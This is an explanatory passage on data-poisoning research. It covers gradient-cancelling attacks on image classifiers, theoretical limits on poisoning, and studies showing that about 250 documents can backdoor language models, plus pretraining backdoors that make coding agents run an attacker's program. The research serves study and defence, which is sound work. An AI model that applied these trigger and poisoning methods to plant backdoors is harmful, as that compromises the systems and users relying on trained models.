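When the whole network trains on the poisoned data, the features change along with the last layer, and the training problem is no longer convex. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) tested attacks designed for convex models on neural networks and found that the attacks had very little effect. The tests used the full MNIST collection of handwritten digits, with 3 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones.

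Some poisoning attacks need a target model, which the attacker usually obtains by training on flipped labels, but flipped labels hardly affect a neural network. Others maximise the loss on the clean and poisoned data together, which does not necessarily raise the error on test images. One such attack lowered the error of a small convolutional network by 0.4 percentage points.

Computing time is another obstacle. The 2017 back-gradient attack, first tried on 1,000 images, optimises its poisoned images one at a time. It took 2,153 hours to run against the convolutional network on the full collection, and raised the error by 0.09 points. Lu and colleagues also found that two older attacks became weaker as the training set grew, even when the poisoned share stayed the same.

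Their own attack trains a second network to produce all the poisoned images together, taking into account how the victim's weights will respond. It did only slightly more damage than the older attacks. A year later, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) introduced gradient cancelling, which did far more damage. The table shows the rise in error in percentage points, again with 3 poisoned images per 100 clean ones.

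| Model and data | Clean error | Label flips | 2022 attack | Gradient cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 7.7% | 1.5 | 2.8 | 23.0 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 2.0% | under 0.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.9% | under 0.1 | 1.1 | 9.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.1% | 0.2 | 5.5 | 13.7 |

A 2022 attack raised the error of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, by about 5 points at this rate. A 2023 attack raised it by about 14, so much of the network's apparent resistance came from the weakness of the earlier attack. The 2022 paper concluded that the convolutional network was the hardest of the three MNIST models to poison, but under gradient cancelling it did worse than the three-layer network.

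The stronger attack relies partly on images with pixel values outside the range found in clean data. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisoned pixels to that range, the rise in error on MNIST fell to 11.3 percentage points for logistic regression, 3.3 for the three-layer network and 5.9 for the convolutional network. Error still rose less for the networks than for the linear classifier, but 5.9 points is a serious rise for the convolutional network, whose error was below 1 per cent before the attack.

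### Why a small share cannot reach every bad model

The 2023 paper also gives a partial explanation for the limits of these attacks. Training can settle at the attacker's target weights only if the gradients of the clean and poisoned data add up to zero there. For two-class logistic regression, write t for y·f(x), which is negative when the target misclassifies an example. The inner product of the weights with the example's gradient is then

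−t / (1 + exp(t)).

A clean example that the target misclassifies contributes a positive amount, so the poisoned examples must contribute enough negative amounts to cancel the total. But no example can contribute less than about −0.28, the minimum, which occurs at t = 1.28. If the clean examples contribute c on average, the attacker needs at least c/0.28 poisoned examples for each clean one.

Suppose that the target misclassifies every clean example and gives them all the same t.

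| t for each clean example | Poisoned examples needed per 100 clean ones | Their distance from the boundary, compared with clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 263 | 1.3 times |
| −0.1 | 19 | 13 times |
| −0.01 | 1.8 | 128 times |

A small group of poisoned examples can therefore reverse every prediction only if the target's weights are tiny and the examples lie very far outside the normal range of inputs. The single example at 101 reversed an SVM this way earlier, leaving it with a weight of about −0.01. Limiting inputs to the normal range prevents this, which fits the weaker results with clipped pixels.

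In a network, the last layer has to satisfy the same kind of condition, and the earlier layers add conditions of their own. For the target models that Lu and colleagues used, the estimated threshold ranged from about 1 to 2.5 poisoned images per clean one. (These estimates use the two-class formula, which predicted the experiments better. The limit they can prove for ten classes is about four times lower.)

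An attacker with 3 images per 100 was far below these thresholds but still did considerable damage. The thresholds rule out particular target models but not every model worse than the clean one, so they don't set a maximum for the error.

### 250 documents

A backdoor attack doesn't have to overcome the clean data in the same way, because it changes the model's behaviour only on inputs that contain the trigger. This matters for large language models, which learn from web text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Earlier work generally assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text. For a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, even 0.1 per cent is hundreds of millions of tokens.

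Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic, questioned that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran each combination three times, for 72 models in all.

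Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the prompt contained the trigger and to write normally otherwise. The team used 300 prompts to compare the perplexity of the model's output, which is high when text is hard to predict, with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

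The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents were 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter one. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, after about the same number of poisoned documents.

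The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

### Larger models, subtler behaviour and later training

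The study pretrained models with at most 13 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to poison larger ones. The poisoned models worked normally without the trigger, and the effect wasn't necessarily permanent. In a separate experiment, the team gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data.

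Producing gibberish is also an unusually simple behaviour that requires no understanding of the request, and a user would notice it at once. The team chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test whether a backdoor planted then would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that a commercial model goes through.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both of these questions. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on the user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program.

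The backdoor survived three further stages of clean training. When the trigger was a company's name in an ordinary file path, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model's rate was only 10.5 per cent. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they scored about the same as clean models on ordinary tests.

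These results show that a more complex backdoor can survive later training, but not that 250 documents are enough to plant one. The 0.1 per cent rate corresponds to about 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the attack succeeded on 1.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent at the full rate with the same seed. Hu and colleagues kept the total amount of text constant, so they can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share. They expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but that is an extrapolation from three small ones.

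An attacker may also poison the data used in later training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies attacks on more than one stage of this training, in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker changes examples of refusals in one stage and reverses some of the judgements about which of two answers is better in another. A developer who relies on later training to weaken a backdoor therefore has to protect the data used in that training as well.

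### How a count can matter more than a share

In a linear SVM, extra clean data can fail to dilute a backdoor. Suppose a spam filter has one feature for an odd string of characters that no clean message contains. In the formula w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, the clean messages contribute nothing to this feature's weight, because their value for it is zero. If the attacker adds k messages in which the feature is 1, its weight can't exceed kC in size, since no multiplier αᵢ is greater than C. As long as C stays fixed, this limit doesn't depend on the number of clean messages.

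Suppose that C is 0.01 and the attacker adds spam messages that contain the string and are labelled "legitimate". Suppose also that each message would score 2 without the string, and that there is enough clean data to keep the other weights from changing. Training then lowers the string's weight by 0.01 for each poisoned message, until these messages score −1 and their hinge loss is zero.

| Poisoned messages | Weight of the string | Score of new spam containing it | Verdict |
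|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1 | 1 | spam |
| 250 | −2.5 | −0.5 | legitimate |
| 500 | −3 | −1 | legitimate |

The numbers resemble those for the language models only because C was chosen to match them. The illustration also depends on C staying fixed as the data grow. If the engineer fixes λ at 0.01 instead, the poisoned share of the data matters again, as it does for the stability bound. The 250 poisoned messages are then enough for a training set of 10,000, but the attacker would need 25,000 for a training set of a million.

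An indiscriminate attack is different because it has to change weights that the clean data also use. Those weights are harder to change when there are more clean messages, which is why the 2023 paper's thresholds are shares of the training data. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiment, the clean data hardly counteracted the white square.

Nobody has established that this explains how language models behave. A language model has no separate weight for each possible trigger, and clean text can change the weights that a backdoor depends on. Souly and colleagues suggest that, to learn a backdoor, a model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poisoned text. They found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many fell into the same step, which fits this idea, but they leave the idea for others to test.

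### What carries over from the simpler classifiers

Neural networks trained on web data are clearly exposed to strangers' data too, and language models are probably more exposed than most spam filters because their developers collect text from far more places than anyone can check. Besides expired domains and Wikipedia, attackers may be able to use public discussion pages, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They also propose a way to estimate how much of the planted text survives the developers' filtering. Experiments that insert poison directly into a training set do not measure this.

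Neural networks, like linear classifiers, can tolerate careless errors in their training data and still be vulnerable to deliberate poisoning. With 3 poisoned images per 100 clean ones, label flips raised the error of ResNet-18 by 0.2 points, while gradient cancelling raised it by 13.7. The flips followed a fixed rule and were spread over all the classes, so correct labels greatly outnumbered false ones in every class. The gradient-cancelling images kept their original labels, so an estimate of how many labels were wrong would not have counted them.

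The size of the damage to a linear classifier can't be used to predict the damage to a neural network. A poisoning rate of 2.9 per cent raised a linear SVM's error on the Enron mail by over 30 points, but the same rate might have a larger or smaller effect on a network that classifies photographs. The figures for language models are in different units. A model that writes gibberish after a trigger may have an unchanged error rate on all other inputs, and a single malicious command could do more harm than thousands of misclassified digits.

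Attack algorithms also need a new design for neural networks, and attacks designed against a linear classifier can work poorly on them. In the 2022 experiments, images designed against logistic regression raised the error of logistic regression by 2.8 percentage points, but raised the error of the two networks by only 0.1 and 0.3. Images designed against the convolutional network raised the error of logistic regression by 3.2 points. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model may therefore do better to design the attack against a complicated model, at least on MNIST.

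The exact guarantees mostly do not extend to neural networks either. The certificates for very wide networks may not hold for ordinary ones. Partition voting still works, but when Lu and colleagues split MNIST among 1,200 convolutional networks, accuracy on clean data fell from 99.1 to 95.5 per cent. For a language model, the developer would have to pretrain many separate models on small parts of the text, and would probably lose far more quality.
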